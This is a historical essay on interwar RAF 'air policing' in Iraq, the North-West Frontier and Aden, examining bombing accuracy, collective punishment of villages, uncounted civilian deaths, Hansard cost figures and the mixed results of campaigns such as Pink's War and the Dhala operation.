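It was even harder to tell hostile people from peaceful ones. Cambridge Clarion's *A documentary on RAF bombing of civilians in 1920s and 1930s* transcribes *Birds of Death*, a Channel 4 documentary in which several airmen described their work. Squadron Leader Kendall, who served in Iraq, said that you could identify hostile Kurds "quite easily" because they were carrying arms and not going about their normal business. This was a poor test because, as Corum notes, large stocks of Ottoman weapons had passed to the tribes. Wing Commander Gale, of the same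 squadron, had lived among Kurds and recalled being furious when his pilot fired a burst at a poor Kurd who was struggling up a mountainside with a donkey.

### Aiming

Air Vice-Marshal Dudgeon explained in the documentary how his flight bombed villages on the Frontier in the 1930s. Three aircraft flew in formation at 6,000 feet without radio. The outer two crews released their bombs when they saw the leader's fall. Then all three aircraft turned back so the crews could look at the dust clouds.

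The higher a crew flew, the further a mistake about the wind would carry its bombs from the target. If one ignores air resistance, a bomb takes about 16 seconds to fall 4,000 feet, and a crew that has misjudged the wind by 20 miles an hour will miss by roughly 150 yards. From 100 feet the fall lasts two and a half seconds, and the same mistake causes a miss of about 25 yards. But one historian of the Waziristan fighting thought that tribesmen could shoot well at aircraft up to 2,500 feet above them, so crews that flew low for accuracy faced some of the danger that air policing was meant to remove.

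Crews sometimes bombed moving people without using bombsights. *Report on the operations carried out in the southern desert* (1928), held in the Qatar Digital Library, is the RAF's own account of its 1927–28 campaign against raiders from Najd, in central Arabia. The raiders scattered over a wide area as soon as they saw or heard aircraft, so there was rarely a definite target. Mechanics moved the bomb releases from the bomb aimer's cockpit to the pilot's, and pilots dropped their bombs by eye from an average of 4,000 feet. The one exception was an attack by three squadrons on a gathering at Es Safa. The leading bomb aimer measured the wind on the way, sent the result to the next formation by wireless, and used a proper sight.

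Roe, citing Omissi, reports that of 182 bombs the RAF dropped on tribesmen on the Frontier in November 1928, 102 (56 per cent) missed the target villages completely. The other 80 landed inside a village, but not necessarily on the house of anyone who had done anything wrong.

John Slessor, who commanded an RAF wing in India in the 1930s, maintained that bombing was "surprisingly accurate" and "never indiscriminate". He cited a March 1932 raid on the house of the Haji of Turangzai, a religious leader hostile to the British. The house stood at the foot of a steep hill, in a small village with a holy man's tomb. Selected crews dived down the hillside and bombed from about 100 feet while their gunners fired to suppress snipers. Ten of their eighteen bombs hit the house.

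The RAF could destroy a particular house if someone had identified it beforehand, the weather was good, and specially chosen crews were willing to fly very low. Roe considers the raid an exception because such crews and conditions were rare. Even then, eight of the eighteen 230-pound bombs missed the house. Slessor says the misses did no other damage, which is possible if they hit the hillside but hard to believe if they fell in the village.

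### Punishing whole communities

When aircrews could find a village but not the guilty men in it, they could punish only the village. According to Hansard (1932), the government told the Commons in March 1932 that aircraft had attacked "certain villages in Bajaur from which a hostile lashkar had collected". The offenders were the men who had joined the lashkar, an armed tribal force, but the aircraft bombed the villages they came from.

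According to MERIP, Britain defended the bombing of entire tribal areas by saying that the Pathans, the main people of the Frontier, recognised only collective responsibility. Walters, in *RAF Inter-War Operations on the North-West Frontier*, writes that the government paid stipends to tribal leaders and in return held them responsible for their tribesmen, although some of these leaders had little influence.

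Army columns had punished people collectively, by burning whole villages, long before aeroplanes did. But a column commander could also arrest a man or question his neighbours, which an airman could not do. The idea of collective responsibility made this limitation look like respect for local custom.

The custom often didn't fit the facts. Major General Gwynn, whom Roe quotes, wrote that the hostile bands of 1930 contained men from many different villages, where many inhabitants opposed them, so bombing those villages would punish the government's potential friends. A Captain Munford thought bombing fell hardest on the poor, the old and the sick, who stayed at home, so that it "hits the innocent and spares the guilty". People who fled to a neighbouring village could also endanger their hosts, whom airmen might mistake for the offenders.

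But collective punishment could work because a crew could threaten a fighter's home without having to identify him, which was also why it was unjust. Walters says that when the government finally allowed the RAF to bomb the leaders' villages in 1930, many of the men in the lashkars dispersed at once. Earlier attacks on the lashkars had only driven them into caves.

Airmen also avoided having to identify people by making rules about places. A notice to Mohmand villages in September 1933, which Roe reproduces, warned that anyone who returned to the prohibited area without written permission would do so "at his own risk". Crews then needed to know only where a person was. Under the Frontier rule against gatherings of ten, they counted people instead of identifying them.

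### Counting the dead

The airmen who dropped the bombs were usually the first to report the results, and sometimes the only ones. Wing Commander Lewis said in the documentary that after bombing a Kurdish village he would fly as low as he could to check that he had hit it. He might see whether a roof had gone, but not who had been under it. Kendall remembered crews asking afterwards, "Did you kill anybody? Do you think?"

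Airmen's reports would miss deaths that happened after the aircraft had left. Lewis described bombs with a 24-hour delay, which the RAF used because villagers had learned to wait out raids in caves. Survivors in Kurdistan and Waziristan told the filmmakers that people, especially children and the old, also died of hunger and cold after leaving their homes.

In July 1924 the Labour MP George Lansbury asked how many people British bombing had killed over the previous five months. William Leach, the junior air minister, replied that the RAF had dropped bombs in Iraq on five occasions and that no casualties "have been reported to Air Headquarters". Lansbury objected that only the airmen were there to know whether they had killed anyone (Hansard 1924).

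A week later Leach went further and said that the operations "had not resulted in any casualties", treating a lack of reports as evidence that nobody had died. In the same sitting, according to Hansard (1924), he said that he couldn't state how many buildings the bombs had destroyed, though a raid on the headquarters of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud had burned several houses and a large tobacco store. Lansbury asked how airmen who couldn't tell what they had damaged could know that nobody was hurt. Leach answered, "I can only speak from the information in our possession."

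The documentary identifies Mahmud's headquarters as the town of Sulaymaniyah, where survivors remembered bombs killing a man in the street and a woman who was throwing out rubbish. "Every family suffered a loss," one of them said. These accounts make it hard to assume that a raid on the town had no victims. They don't prove Leach wrong about 1924, because the survivors were speaking some seventy years later and the one who dated his injury put it 69 years back, in about 1923. Dudgeon said of his raids on the Frontier that "nobody got killed", while a man from Waziristan told the same filmmakers that a bomb had hit his house and killed his mother, though they may have been talking about different raids.

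Ministers often lacked exact records of the bombing itself. The air minister said that exact information about the bombs dropped in Iraq over the past year was not available, and that the targets were usually camps that "would have no name on the map" (Hansard, 1922). Another minister said that it was impossible to divide the operations against the Najd raiders into a specific number of bombing expeditions (Hansard, 1928).

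Some of this ignorance was deliberate. The documentary quotes a letter in which Trenchard told his commander in Iraq not to report the tonnage of bombs or the casualties, because such news might give "a wrong sense of proportion at home". Corum says the RAF learned to describe casualties vaguely.

Not everyone wanted low figures. Harris had boasted of the casualties his aircraft could inflict, and a senior Indian Army officer belittled a 1925 RAF campaign for inflicting only eleven casualties. Press reports could be guesses too. Dominion's *Daring Air Force Raids* (1928) told New Zealand readers that three days of attacks on the Najd raiders had killed "probably fifty". It then described a raid at Safa, apparently the one in which the RAF had aimed so carefully, and said the exact casualties were unknown but "certainly severe".

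Officials sometimes did arrive at a number, as they did at Samawah. But most operations left no count made on the ground, so these numbers can't be added into a reliable total for Iraq or the Frontier. Some operations may have no recorded deaths only because nobody looked for any.

### Whether accuracy mattered

Satia argues that the British tolerated these failures because they thought of Iraq as a deceptive country and believed that air control could work through fear. When people complained that airmen had failed to see things, Arnold Wilson, the head of the civil administration, replied that all such complaints were exaggerated and that mirages prevented anyone on the ground from judging a pilot fairly. He called assessing the effects of bombing "a matter of guesswork". According to Satia, the Air Ministry then met criticism of inaccuracy with a new theory, which one official summed up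 as "terror". Under this theory, air control would work even if the bombs missed, because every villager would think that the man in the aeroplane was looking at him, and nobody below could tell a reconnaissance flight from a raid.

Newton describes how Special Service Officers encouraged people to believe that every aeroplane overhead was looking for them, and how aircraft flew over defiant camps in Transjordan at night "to impress them". A theory that relied on this impression also made failure hard to recognise, since any flight could count as having done some good.

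Gordon's plan for Somaliland in 1920 already relied on demoralising the enemy, and Chamier was recommending terror by 1921, so this theory was not a late answer to critics. Chamier's version also needed a fair degree of accuracy, because the RAF couldn't make an example of a prominent village without finding and destroying it. Indifference about who got hit didn't depend on ideas about Arabia, either. In a 1921 passage about air war in general, quoted by MERIP, the Air Staff suggested that it might be better "to preserve appearances" by nominally limiting bombing to military targets, although air warfare had made such restrictions "obsolete and impossible".

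The RAF also worked hard to bomb accurately, using photographic montages, officers in the villages and low-level attacks, and it had practical reasons to. The inverted blockade could still work if bombs missed a particular house, since a near miss would keep the owner away, but it failed if they hit the wrong village, because people there had no terms to accept and the offenders went on living at home. Bombing also had to get results to be feared. On the Frontier, Roe writes, tribesmen knew from experience that they had little to fear from a retaliatory air attack unless troops came with it.

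## What air policing cost and who paid

Replacing infantry with aircraft saved Britain less in Iraq than the Otago Daily Times (1929) claimed. In May 1929 the New Zealand newspaper reported a saving of at least £18 million a year. It compared the garrison of 1921, which had cost £20 million a year, with the five RAF squadrons then in Iraq, which cost less than a tenth as much. Both figures are roughly right, but most of the fall came before the RAF took command in October 1922, and by 1928 the Iraqi government was paying a third of the cost of the forces in its country.

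### Britain's bill for Iraq

A written answer in Hansard gives the fullest yearly series of British and Iraqi government spending on forces in Iraq, starting in April 1921. For the year before, the table adds the army's spending, from another answer in Hansard, to the air force's, from Hansard (1926). The battalions include Indian troops and levies.

| Year (April to March) | Cost to Britain | Cost to Iraq | Infantry battalions at start of year | RAF squadrons at start of year |
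|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–21 | £38.1m | – | – | – |
| 1921–22 | £20.7m | £0.37m | 43 | 5 |
| 1922–23 | £7.2m | £0.53m | 15 | 8 |
| 1923–24 | £5.7m | £0.45m | 13 | 8 |
| 1924–25 | £4.4m | £0.71m | 8 | 8 |
| 1925–26 | £4.0m | £1.09m | 8 | 8 |
| 1926–27 | £3.4m | £0.91m | 8 | 8 |
| 1927–28 | £2.1m | £1.10m | 5 | 5 |

Other sources give different figures, mostly because they cover different spending. The £38.1 million for 1920–21 includes spending in Persia, where Britain also had troops. A Hansard answer for Iraq alone, including civil spending, gives about £32 million for the same year, so Persia probably accounts for the difference of about £6 million.

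Suppressing the 1920 revolt in Iraq must have cost Britain a good deal less than the roughly £38 million given in the Dupuy Institute's *Iraq Revolt of 1920* (2016) or the £40 million given by Corum. The £38 million is what Britain spent on all its forces in Iraq and Persia that year, including a large garrison it would have had to pay anyway.

As Chancellor of the Exchequer, Churchill published a lower set of figures, which Scovill reproduces. They fall from £20.1 million in 1921–22 to £1.6 million in 1927–28, and from 1923 onwards they match, to the pound, the payments for "defence" in a Hansard answer of 1930. They are between £460,000 and £710,000 a year below those in the table, probably because they leave out the levies, which the table includes among the British forces. Omissi's figure of less than £3.5 million for 1925, which MERIP quotes, fits Churchill's narrower count.

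The defence payments then fell from £1.65 million in 1927–28 to less than £300,000 the next year, although the RAF still had five squadrons in Iraq. The drop was almost certainly due to a change in bookkeeping. According to Hansard (1930), Parliament had required the budget for Middle Eastern services to cover the whole cost of the RAF in Iraq for the five years up to 1928. After that, the budget seems to have covered only the extra cost of keeping the squadrons abroad. In Hansard (1929), the air minister put the full cost of the British forces in Iraq, Palestine and Transjordan at about £1.75 million, but said that stationing them there accounted for only £250,000 in extra cost. The remaining Iraqi spending moved to the air force's own budget in 1933, according to Hansard.

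Policing Iraq was therefore either fairly cheap or nearly free, depending on whether Britain would have kept those squadrons anyway. Trenchard could not easily claim that it would, because he told the Lords in 1930 that the RAF had taken on policing since its peacetime expense would otherwise have come on top of the army's and the navy's (Hansard). If the squadrons existed partly to police the empire, their full cost is the fairer measure. Infantry battalions also drew pay at home, so anyone who counts only the extra cost of aircraft abroad should do the same for soldiers.

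### How much the air scheme saved

According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons in March 1922 that the British and Indian garrisons in Iraq cost about £500,000 a month, down from about £3 million in March 1920 and £2.25 million in March 1921. Salmond didn't take command for another six months. By then the army had made most of the savings that newspapers later attributed to the RAF, largely by sending battalions away.

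The air scheme still deserves some of the credit, because the government withdrew those battalions expecting the RAF to take over, and it added three squadrons that year. But Churchill was looking for other savings too. His agenda, in *Great Britain and Iraq*, a set of excerpts from his papers, lists a "critical examination of present military charges, station by station, unit by unit" as well as possible control by the air force.

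The saving is better measured by comparing the two schemes that officials chose between at the Cairo Conference. Trenchard recalled that the ordinary defence scheme would have cost about £10 million a year and the air scheme £4 million, with a promise of early reductions. Walters gives £3–4 million for the air scheme. The air scheme actually cost £5.7 million in 1923–24, its first full year, and did not fall to £4.0 million until 1925–26.

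If an army garrison would have cost £10 million in each of the air scheme's first three full years, the scheme saved about £16 million over that period. That is less than the *Otago Daily Times* claimed for a single year, but it was a large sum for a government that had considered retreating to Basra to save money. The £10 million figure is weak, because Trenchard was remembering an estimate from nine years earlier that nobody had tested, and an army garrison would probably have shrunk too as the country grew calmer.

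### Lord Lloyd's objection

In the 1930 debate, Lord Lloyd, a former governor of Bombay and High Commissioner in Egypt, accepted that the RAF had saved money in Iraq but thought the saving "very much smaller than appears from the figures". He said people compared £20 million with £1.5 million without mentioning that the first figure was so high because Britain had been paying for a rebellion and its aftermath, an unstable position against the Turks, and long supply lines to a large force in northern Persia. He added that Britain still maintained some 12,000 to 14,000 levies, whose cost belonged in the total.

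The garrison was already costing £3 million a month in March 1920, four months before the revolt began. In November 1920, near the end of the revolt, the estimate in Hansard (1920) was about £2.5 million a month for the troops, excluding pensions and capital spending, and £82,000 for the air force. But after the reinforcements of that summer, Britain still had 43 battalions in Iraq in April 1921, so the revolt helped keep the bill high in 1921–22.

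Lloyd's point about Persia fits the earlier years better. The army's figures include spending in Persia for 1919–20 and 1920–21 but not for 1921–22, the year of the £20 million, though troops in Iraq may still have been guarding supply lines for part of that year.

His point about Turkey is the strongest. Turkey disputed Iraq's northern border until after the League of Nations ruled on it in December 1925. Between April 1926 and April 1928, Britain cut its forces in Iraq from eight infantry battalions to three and from eight squadrons to five. Better relations with Turkey would have allowed cuts under any system of defence, and air control can't explain why Britain needed fewer aircraft.

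The air minister, Lord Thomson, replied that Lloyd was wrong about the levies. He said the £1.5 million covered "every charge, levies and all", as well as a contribution to the Iraqi army. He was probably right, and Lloyd's figure for the levies looks several years out of date, since Scovill reports that only two battalions remained by November 1928. But Thomson didn't answer the objection to the starting point. He repeated that Britain had spent £20 million in the past.

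Lloyd and Field Marshal Plumer also argued that a garrison had an advantage over aircraft because its soldiers lived among people and got to know them. Thomson agreed that a battalion of British infantry made an excellent ambassador, but called it "a somewhat expensive form of ambassador".

### The Mohmand comparison

Trenchard's most striking figures came from the Mohmand country on the North-West Frontier. In 1908 and again in 1927, a religious leader there called for a holy war and raised armed bands against the British. The government sent an army column the first time and aircraft the second time.

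| | Army column, 1908 | Aircraft, 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1,800,000 rupees | 23,000 rupees |
| Time taken | One month | Two days |
| Deaths on the British side | 52 | None |
| Wounded on the British side | 205 | None |
| Mohmand losses | About 450 killed | 40–50 casualties |

At the exchange rates of the time, the column cost about £120,000 and the aircraft about £1,700. The column cost 78 times as much as the aircraft, which Trenchard rounded to eighty. He left out the column's many sick men, including its cholera cases, and said such illness hardly ever occurred in air operations.

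The two forces had different tasks, however. The 1908 column invaded Mohmand territory to punish the tribes and, by Trenchard's own account, burned villages and large stocks of supplies. In June 1927, between one and two thousand Mohmands fired on a line of posts near Shabkadar, at the edge of British territory. The RAF began bombing that evening, and the attackers had scattered by the morning of 8 June, according to Hansard (1927), which puts their casualties at 20 to 50. Another answer in Hansard (1927) describes the bombing as defensive and the disturbances as of only local importance.

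Trenchard might have replied that speed made an invasion unnecessary. He argued that the preparations of 1908 had hardened the tribes because they suspected that the British meant to invade. This is plausible, but the two episodes differ too much in size for a comparison to show it. If the 1908 rising was much more serious from the start, the comparison shows only that a smaller problem cost less to solve.

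What the 23,000 rupees paid for is also unclear. Trenchard mentioned that a column stood by at Shabkadar in case the aircraft failed, but he didn't say whether the sum included its cost. A rough official estimate in Hansard puts the upkeep of a bombing squadron in Iraq at £120,000 a year, or about £330 a day. At that rate, 23,000 rupees would pay for one squadron for about five days. The Auckland Star (1927) reported that nineteen aircraft, roughly a squadron and a half, made attacks on four days. The sum is therefore about what the squadrons would have cost to maintain during the fighting, but India had to maintain them for the rest of the year too. The army's figure may also leave out ordinary pay. Trenchard gave no breakdown of either figure.

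Neither success lasted long. The Mohmands were fighting British forces again in 1915, seven years after the column withdrew. The RAF was bombing in Mohmand country again in 1933, six years after its two-day success, and a larger campaign followed in 1935. Judged by how long their effects lasted, the two methods were about equal. Aircraft still look much cheaper, though the true cost ratio must be well below eighty to one once the waiting column and the year-round cost of the squadrons are included.

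### The full cost

Trenchard sensibly proposed to the Lords that the air force should take over a duty only if it could do it better for the same money, or equally well for less. Applying this test requires counting all the costs over a given period: the aircraft and their bases, the forces that support them, the cost of each operation multiplied by the number of operations, and any costs borne by other people. Deaths need a separate count, because a total in pounds or rupees would not show who died.

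**Equipment.** The RAF began cheaply in Iraq because it already owned its aircraft. Scovill describes its main bomber there in 1922–23, the D.H.9a, as a 1918 design, and several other types were also left over from the war. The early accounts are therefore a poor guide to the cost of building such a force from nothing. The Air Staff's scheme of March 1920 also relied on transport aircraft the RAF had yet to develop. Much of this expense fell outside Iraq, and the Air Ministry didn't normally keep its accounts by territory. Leach, the junior air minister, told Parliament that it would take considerable labour to work out exactly what the squadrons in Iraq and Palestine cost (Hansard, 1924).

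Operating aircraft from a new region could also mean paying for bases. Admiral Beatty told the Lords that flying boats could not replace the navy's patrols in the Persian Gulf without support ships or expensive shore bases, so he saw no saving there.

The case for aircraft is strongest on the government's own casualties. In Waziristan in 1925 the RAF lost two airmen when one aircraft crashed, probably shot down by tribesmen. The official despatch in The London Gazette called this "a small price to pay" by the standards of frontier fighting. Lloyd recalled that the army had suffered 3,000 casualties in reconquering Waziristan after 1919. According to Scovill, enemy action killed only one soldier and wounded fourteen in Salmond's 1923 campaign in Kurdistan, even though it relied on columns of troops as well as aircraft. But figures for British and Indian casualties leave out the Iraqi soldiers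 who gradually took over the ground fighting. In 1931 and 1932 Sheikh Ahmed of Barzan's men defeated them in the Kurdish mountains before the RAF intervened.

Flying squadrons accounted for perhaps a fifth of what the British and Iraqi governments spent on armed force in Iraq in 1927–28. At £120,000 each, the five squadrons there would have cost about £600,000. The RAF spent £1.39 million in Iraq that year, which also covered armoured cars and other services. The rest of Britain's spending and the Iraqi government's brought the total to £3.2 million.

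The accounts show that London paid India £957,175 for defence in Iraq in 1923–24, and about £2.3 million over the seven years to 1930. These payments at least partly contradict Corum's claim that India's military budget paid for the Indian troops who stayed on, giving British taxpayers "a pretty good deal". India may still have borne other costs, such as the men's initial training. On the North-West Frontier, by contrast, India paid for both the soldiers and the aircraft.

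**Costs to Iraq.** The Iraqi government's military spending tripled as its army grew, from £370,000 in 1921–22 to £1.1 million in 1927–28. Britain contributed nothing until 1925, and its first grant was £90,000 (Hansard, 1925). Shifting costs to Iraq explains only part of Britain's saving, because between 1923–24 and 1927–28 Britain's yearly bill fell by £3.6 million while Iraq's rose by about £660,000. A new state would have wanted its own army anyway, but Iraq had to raise the money from a population that included people as poor as those at Samawah.

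The people who were bombed also paid. After the Waziristan operations of 1925, according to the despatch in The London Gazette, one section of a tribe surrendered its 13 rifles and paid a fine, another tribe settled an old fine in full, and a third paid more than 7,000 rupees. The commander acknowledged that air action hadn't produced all of these results by itself. Nobody drew up a comparable account of the houses, crops, animals and working days that people lost in Iraq or on the Frontier, so any total for air policing omits these losses, even though the policy was supposed to work by inflicting them.

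Even when each operation is cheap, total spending and deaths can be large if the government orders operations more often. The 1908 column cost as much as 78 air operations like the one in 1927. If all of the forty or fifty Mohmand casualties in 1927 were deaths, ten such operations would have killed as many Mohmands as the column did, at about an eighth of its cost. Official spending and British casualties could therefore have fallen while Mohmand deaths rose.

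Aden shows how low costs could lead to more operations. The Imam of Yemen had occupied part of the protectorate for eight years, and the tribes there had asked for help in vain. Driving him out with troops would have cost £6–10 million. In 1928 a single RAF squadron did it in about six weeks, with one accidental death on the British side and about twenty deaths on the other. Trenchard believed the campaign cost about £8,000 and presented this as a huge saving. But Britain had been unwilling to pay for the army's plan for eight years, so the £8,000 was new spending on a campaign that would probably not have taken place without aircraft. The tribes may well have thought it worth the money.

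Corum thinks the effects of air control alone were usually short-lived, and that a bombed tribe would often offend again within a year or so. Plumer raised a similar worry in 1930, calling it "false economy" to spend anything on public security without laying a basis for permanent peace. Palestine gives his warning some support. Walters says its garrison had cost £3.5 million a year and that air control cut the bill by more than half. But the government had to send three battalions in 1929 and thousands of troops after the revolt of 1936, when it ended air control. The RAF had doubted from the start that air control suited Palestine, so it doesn't deserve all the blame, but the savings of the 1920s look smaller once the later campaigns are counted.

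To deal with the problem of repeated use, Trenchard asked Thomson to list every use of aircraft on the Frontier over the previous five years, with its cost, and to compare the total cost with that of five years in which the army had done most of the work. Thomson offered to prepare a paper about casualties, "showing how few they have been".

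## What air policing achieved, and with how much help from ground troops

The savings mattered only if air policing worked, and people disagreed about what counted as success. In most of the successes that Trenchard described to the Lords in 1930, raiders stopped raiding or an invader went home. The Colonial Office also needed King Faisal, whom Britain had put on the Iraqi throne in 1921, to stay in power and have his orders obeyed outside Baghdad. Field Marshal Plumer wanted people to accept the government even when no aeroplane was overhead.

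Britain's demands ranged from the return of a few camels to the end of a nationalist revolt, and its aircraft had anywhere from almost no help on the ground to tens of thousands of soldiers.

| Campaign | Demand | Forces on the ground | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Mahmud, Kurdistan, from 1923 | Give up his bid to rule Kurdistan | Army and police columns | Three to four years | He submitted, then rebelled again in 1930 |
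| Pink's War, Waziristan, 1925 | Captives, rifles and fines | None in the fighting | 54 days | Tribes accepted terms; district fairly quiet until 1936 |
| Imam of Yemen, Aden, 1928 | Leave the town of Dhala | About 1,000 tribesmen and 50 soldiers | About two months | He lost Dhala but kept other land |
| Sheikh Mahmud, 1930–31 | End his revolt | Two mounted Iraqi columns | Seven months | He surrendered on terms |
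| Sheikh Ahmed of Barzan, 1931–32 | End his revolt | Three battalions, artillery and police | Seven months | He fled to Turkey |
| Arab revolt, Palestine, 1936–39 | End the revolt | Many thousands of troops | Three years | It ended after a political compromise |
| Faqir of Ipi, Waziristan, 1936–39 | End the revolt | About 60,000 troops | Three years | British forces never caught him |

### Raids, fines and stolen camels

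Aircraft were most effective at enforcing small demands. In March 1921 about a hundred Mahsuds from Waziristan stole 50 camels and then fought an Indian army detachment, inflicting 36 casualties. Corum reports that the RAF dropped 154 bombs on the Mahsud capital and that the area soon quieted down. In southern Iraq, Sheikh Salim al-Khayyun surrendered after aircraft bombed his house, according to the Qatar Digital Library's *‘Iraq Command Report April, 1924-November, 1926*.

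The Quteibi tribe, near Aden, submitted after three days of bombing over unpaid fines. The IBCC Digital Archive's *Operations in the Aden Protectorate and Air Operations Round Aden* describes a salvo falling outside a cave where some of the chief offenders were hiding. Even in that operation, the RAF had some help on the ground from loyal tribesmen, who drove another group out of a valley before aircraft could bomb it.

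These results seldom lasted. Corum estimates that a bombed tribe would often offend again within a year or so. The Mahsuds fit this estimate, since the army was fighting them again in 1922.

Raiders from Najd were harder to coerce because they had no villages within easy reach. The RAF attacked them twice in the winter of 1923–24. The RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1923* credits further air action in 1924 with bringing about a treaty between Najd and Iraq that was meant to end the raids, but the RAF was fighting raiders from Najd again in 1927. *Desert Talons* (Rundquist, 2009) describes how the RAF tried to clear a strip of desert 70 miles wide so that raiders would be easier to see. The RAF ordered thousands of Najd tribespeople, few of whom had raided anyone, to march away for four days. They refused to go south, and when aircraft dropped warning bombs, most went north into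 Iraq to ask for asylum.

In 1930 Trenchard reported a better result. Some 7,000 tribesmen who had invaded Iraq and Kuwait had recently surrendered to the RAF, and he put the losses at two camels. But they had rebelled against Ibn Saud, the ruler of Najd, and his army was already hunting them, so they had other reasons to surrender to the British.

### Pink's War

The best evidence for aircraft acting alone comes from a 1925 campaign in South Waziristan, which Roe, in *'Pink's War'*, calls the only independent air campaign on the North-West Frontier. It was named after its commander, Wing Commander Richard Pink. The main offenders were the Abdur Rahman Khel, a section of the Mahsuds. With three neighbouring sections they had kidnapped several Hindus, and a gang that included some of their men had stolen 27 rifles from a police post. They wanted a pardon and a doubling of their government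 allowance. The government refused, and on 5 March it demanded the return of two captives and full assemblies of the tribes to hear its terms. It wanted cash, livestock and rifles from one section.

Pink began with 26 aeroplanes and about 260 men. From 9 March they attacked some forty targets spread over 50 or 60 square miles of mountains. The captives came back within a week, but a settlement took much longer. Pink stopped the bombing several times for talks that failed. In March, the Abdur Rahman Khel came close to an agreement but then quarrelled among themselves. Two of the other sections handed over rifles on 18 April. On 1 May the Abdur Rahman Khel accepted terms that included a fine of 16 rifles.

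The bombing worked partly through its effect on neighbouring groups. Many of the Abdur Rahman Khel had grazing land in Afghanistan and could have waited there in safety. Some set out, but sections living along the route turned them back for fear of being bombed. Some friendly villages also stopped sheltering them. The Iraqi Ministry of Defence later hoped for the same result when it advised dropping warnings on neighbouring clans.

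The Government of India estimated that 154 tons of bombs had killed or wounded eleven people, or one casualty for every 14 tons. The real number was probably higher. Roe notes that tribes usually concealed their losses, and he describes "numerous" casualties in a large attack on 4 April and again five days later, when aircraft caught a party of tribesmen in the open. Two British airmen died. The RAF in India was 27 aeroplanes short when the campaign began and 85 short when it ended, so it would have had trouble fighting another campaign soon afterwards.

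No soldiers fought in Pink's War, but the army's campaigns between 1919 and 1923 had already brought most of the Mahsud sections to terms, leaving the Abdur Rahman Khel as the last to hold out. Many of Pink's aircraft flew from a fort at Miramshah, and crews in trouble could land at Sorarogha, inside Mahsud country. A British Resident handled the negotiations. The RAF had shown that it could coerce an isolated group in a district the army had recently fought its way into, but not that it could have done the army's earlier work.

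Waziristan stayed fairly peaceful for the next eleven years. Roe credits a combination of regular troops, locally recruited Scouts, tribal police and the RAF. In the 1930 debate, recorded in Hansard, Lord Lloyd credited the military roads the army had built through Waziristan and the work they had brought to local people. He said there had been no raids into British territory for four years. Pink's War had ended five years earlier, so the timing fits either the roads or the air campaign as the cause. The army never again let the RAF run a campaign on the Frontier alone, so air power was not tested there by itself again.

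### How the Imam lost Dhala

The Aden campaign of 1928 looks more impressive at first, because the opponent was a ruler with garrisons in fortified towns. Trenchard told the House of Lords that one squadron had driven the Imam of Yemen out of the Aden Protectorate, the tribal country around the port, and that the Imam had "never crossed the border again". The British-Yemeni Society's *Aubrey Rickards*, a biography of the RAF's intelligence officer at Aden, gives a fuller account.

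In February 1928 one of the Imam's commanders kidnapped two sheikhs from the Protectorate. Aircraft bombed his border garrisons, and the captives were free by March. Britain then offered the Imam a treaty that would recognise his independence and adjust the frontier slightly in his favour. According to Hansard (1928), Britain agreed to his request for more time on condition that he left Dhala by 20 June as a sign of good faith.

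The Imam let the date pass. The squadron resumed bombing on 25 June and later attacked military targets in four towns inside Yemen, but his men stayed in Dhala. Encouraged by the bombing, local tribesmen attacked a Yemeni post at Sulaik and drove out its garrison. On 14 July the exiled Amir of Dhala took the town with about a thousand tribesmen and fifty soldiers from Lahej, a neighbouring state, while aircraft covered them. Rickards went with them, and the acting British Resident praised "his driving power in getting them forward". By the end of August the Imam's forces had left almost the whole district.

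The aircraft and the tribesmen probably would not have taken Dhala without each other. The tribes had asked for help for eight years but could not free the town themselves, and nearly three weeks of bombing had not driven out its occupiers. Britain avoided using its own infantry because the tribesmen fought on the ground.

Trenchard also exaggerated the result. In November 1928 a minister told the Lords that the Imam still held part of Yafa and about half of the Audhali country, both inside the Protectorate (Hansard (1928)). The Imam had withdrawn only from the part of the border that surveyors had marked out in 1904. By about 1931 his troops had also occupied Al 'Ain, in the Beihan valley. In a letter in the Qatar Digital Library's *The Yemen*, an official at Aden proposed bombing the Imam's garrisons again, with tribal forces on the ground, as in 1928. The British and Yemeni governments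 signed a treaty in February 1934.

### The Kurdish revolts

Sheikh Mahmud wanted to rule Kurdistan, and he and his followers cared far more about that than they would have about a fine of rifles. In the spring of 1923, after a Turkish force had withdrawn from northern Iraq into Persia, Salmond moved against him. According to the RAF Air Historical Branch, aircraft dropped proclamations and bombed villages where Mahmud's forces were staying, but Salmond also sent a column from Kirkuk with three fresh battalions. Mahmud fled to Persia when the column arrived. He returned within months and proclaimed himself king. The British offered to leave him alone if he stayed within a certain area. He didn't, so the RAF bombed his house and he withdrew again.

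Corum writes that the RAF bombed Mahmud's capital, Sulaymaniyah, for several months without noticeably affecting his morale or that of his supporters. A combined air and ground campaign forced him into exile after about three years. *Mahmud Barzanji revolts* dates his submission to 1927. Aircraft mainly scouted for the ground columns and attacked when troops had cornered the rebels. One army officer who took part thought the airmen consistently exaggerated the casualties they inflicted.

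Mahmud returned in October 1930, after an election in Kurdistan turned into a riot. This time the Iraqi army led the campaign with two mounted columns. According to Corum, aircraft attacked Mahmud's forces only after soldiers had found them and pinned them down. The British banned the bombing of villages because they expected such bombing to win him support.

The Auckland Star gave the aircraft a bigger part in the final weeks. It reported that Mahmud had moved north into country where no column could catch his lightly equipped men, so aircraft watched and bombed them while the columns followed to restore government authority. The two accounts may describe different stages. Mahmud surrendered in the spring of 1931 on terms that spared his life, paid him an allowance from his estates and let him live with his family in a place chosen by the Iraqi government. These terms rewarded him for surrendering,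 which bombing alone could not do.

Sheikh Ahmed of Barzan rebelled next. Between December 1931 and June 1932, three battalions, a machine-gun company, an artillery battery and 200 police fought him while the RAF bombed his territory, until he fled to Turkey.

Corum concludes that air power alone put down none of the serious rebellions in Iraq. This doesn't quite prove that it couldn't have, because commanders sent troops where they expected hard fighting. The failure of the bombing at Sulaymaniyah is better evidence that air power alone was not enough. But Corum also thinks that a couple of aircraft could support a column of troops as well as a cavalry battalion could, which helps explain how Britain and Iraq managed with so few soldiers.

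Senior airmen knew that they needed troops. Slessor, quoted by Rundquist, called land forces "an essential complement to the RAF in air control". Armoured cars secured landing grounds, patrolled towns and checked what the bombs had hit, and levies knew the country and its languages. Corum shows that the RAF's own accounts gradually stopped mentioning this help. Salmond gave the army full credit in 1925, but accounts from the 1930s played down the ground forces' role, and one published in 1945 left it out.

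### The Turkish withdrawal of 1924

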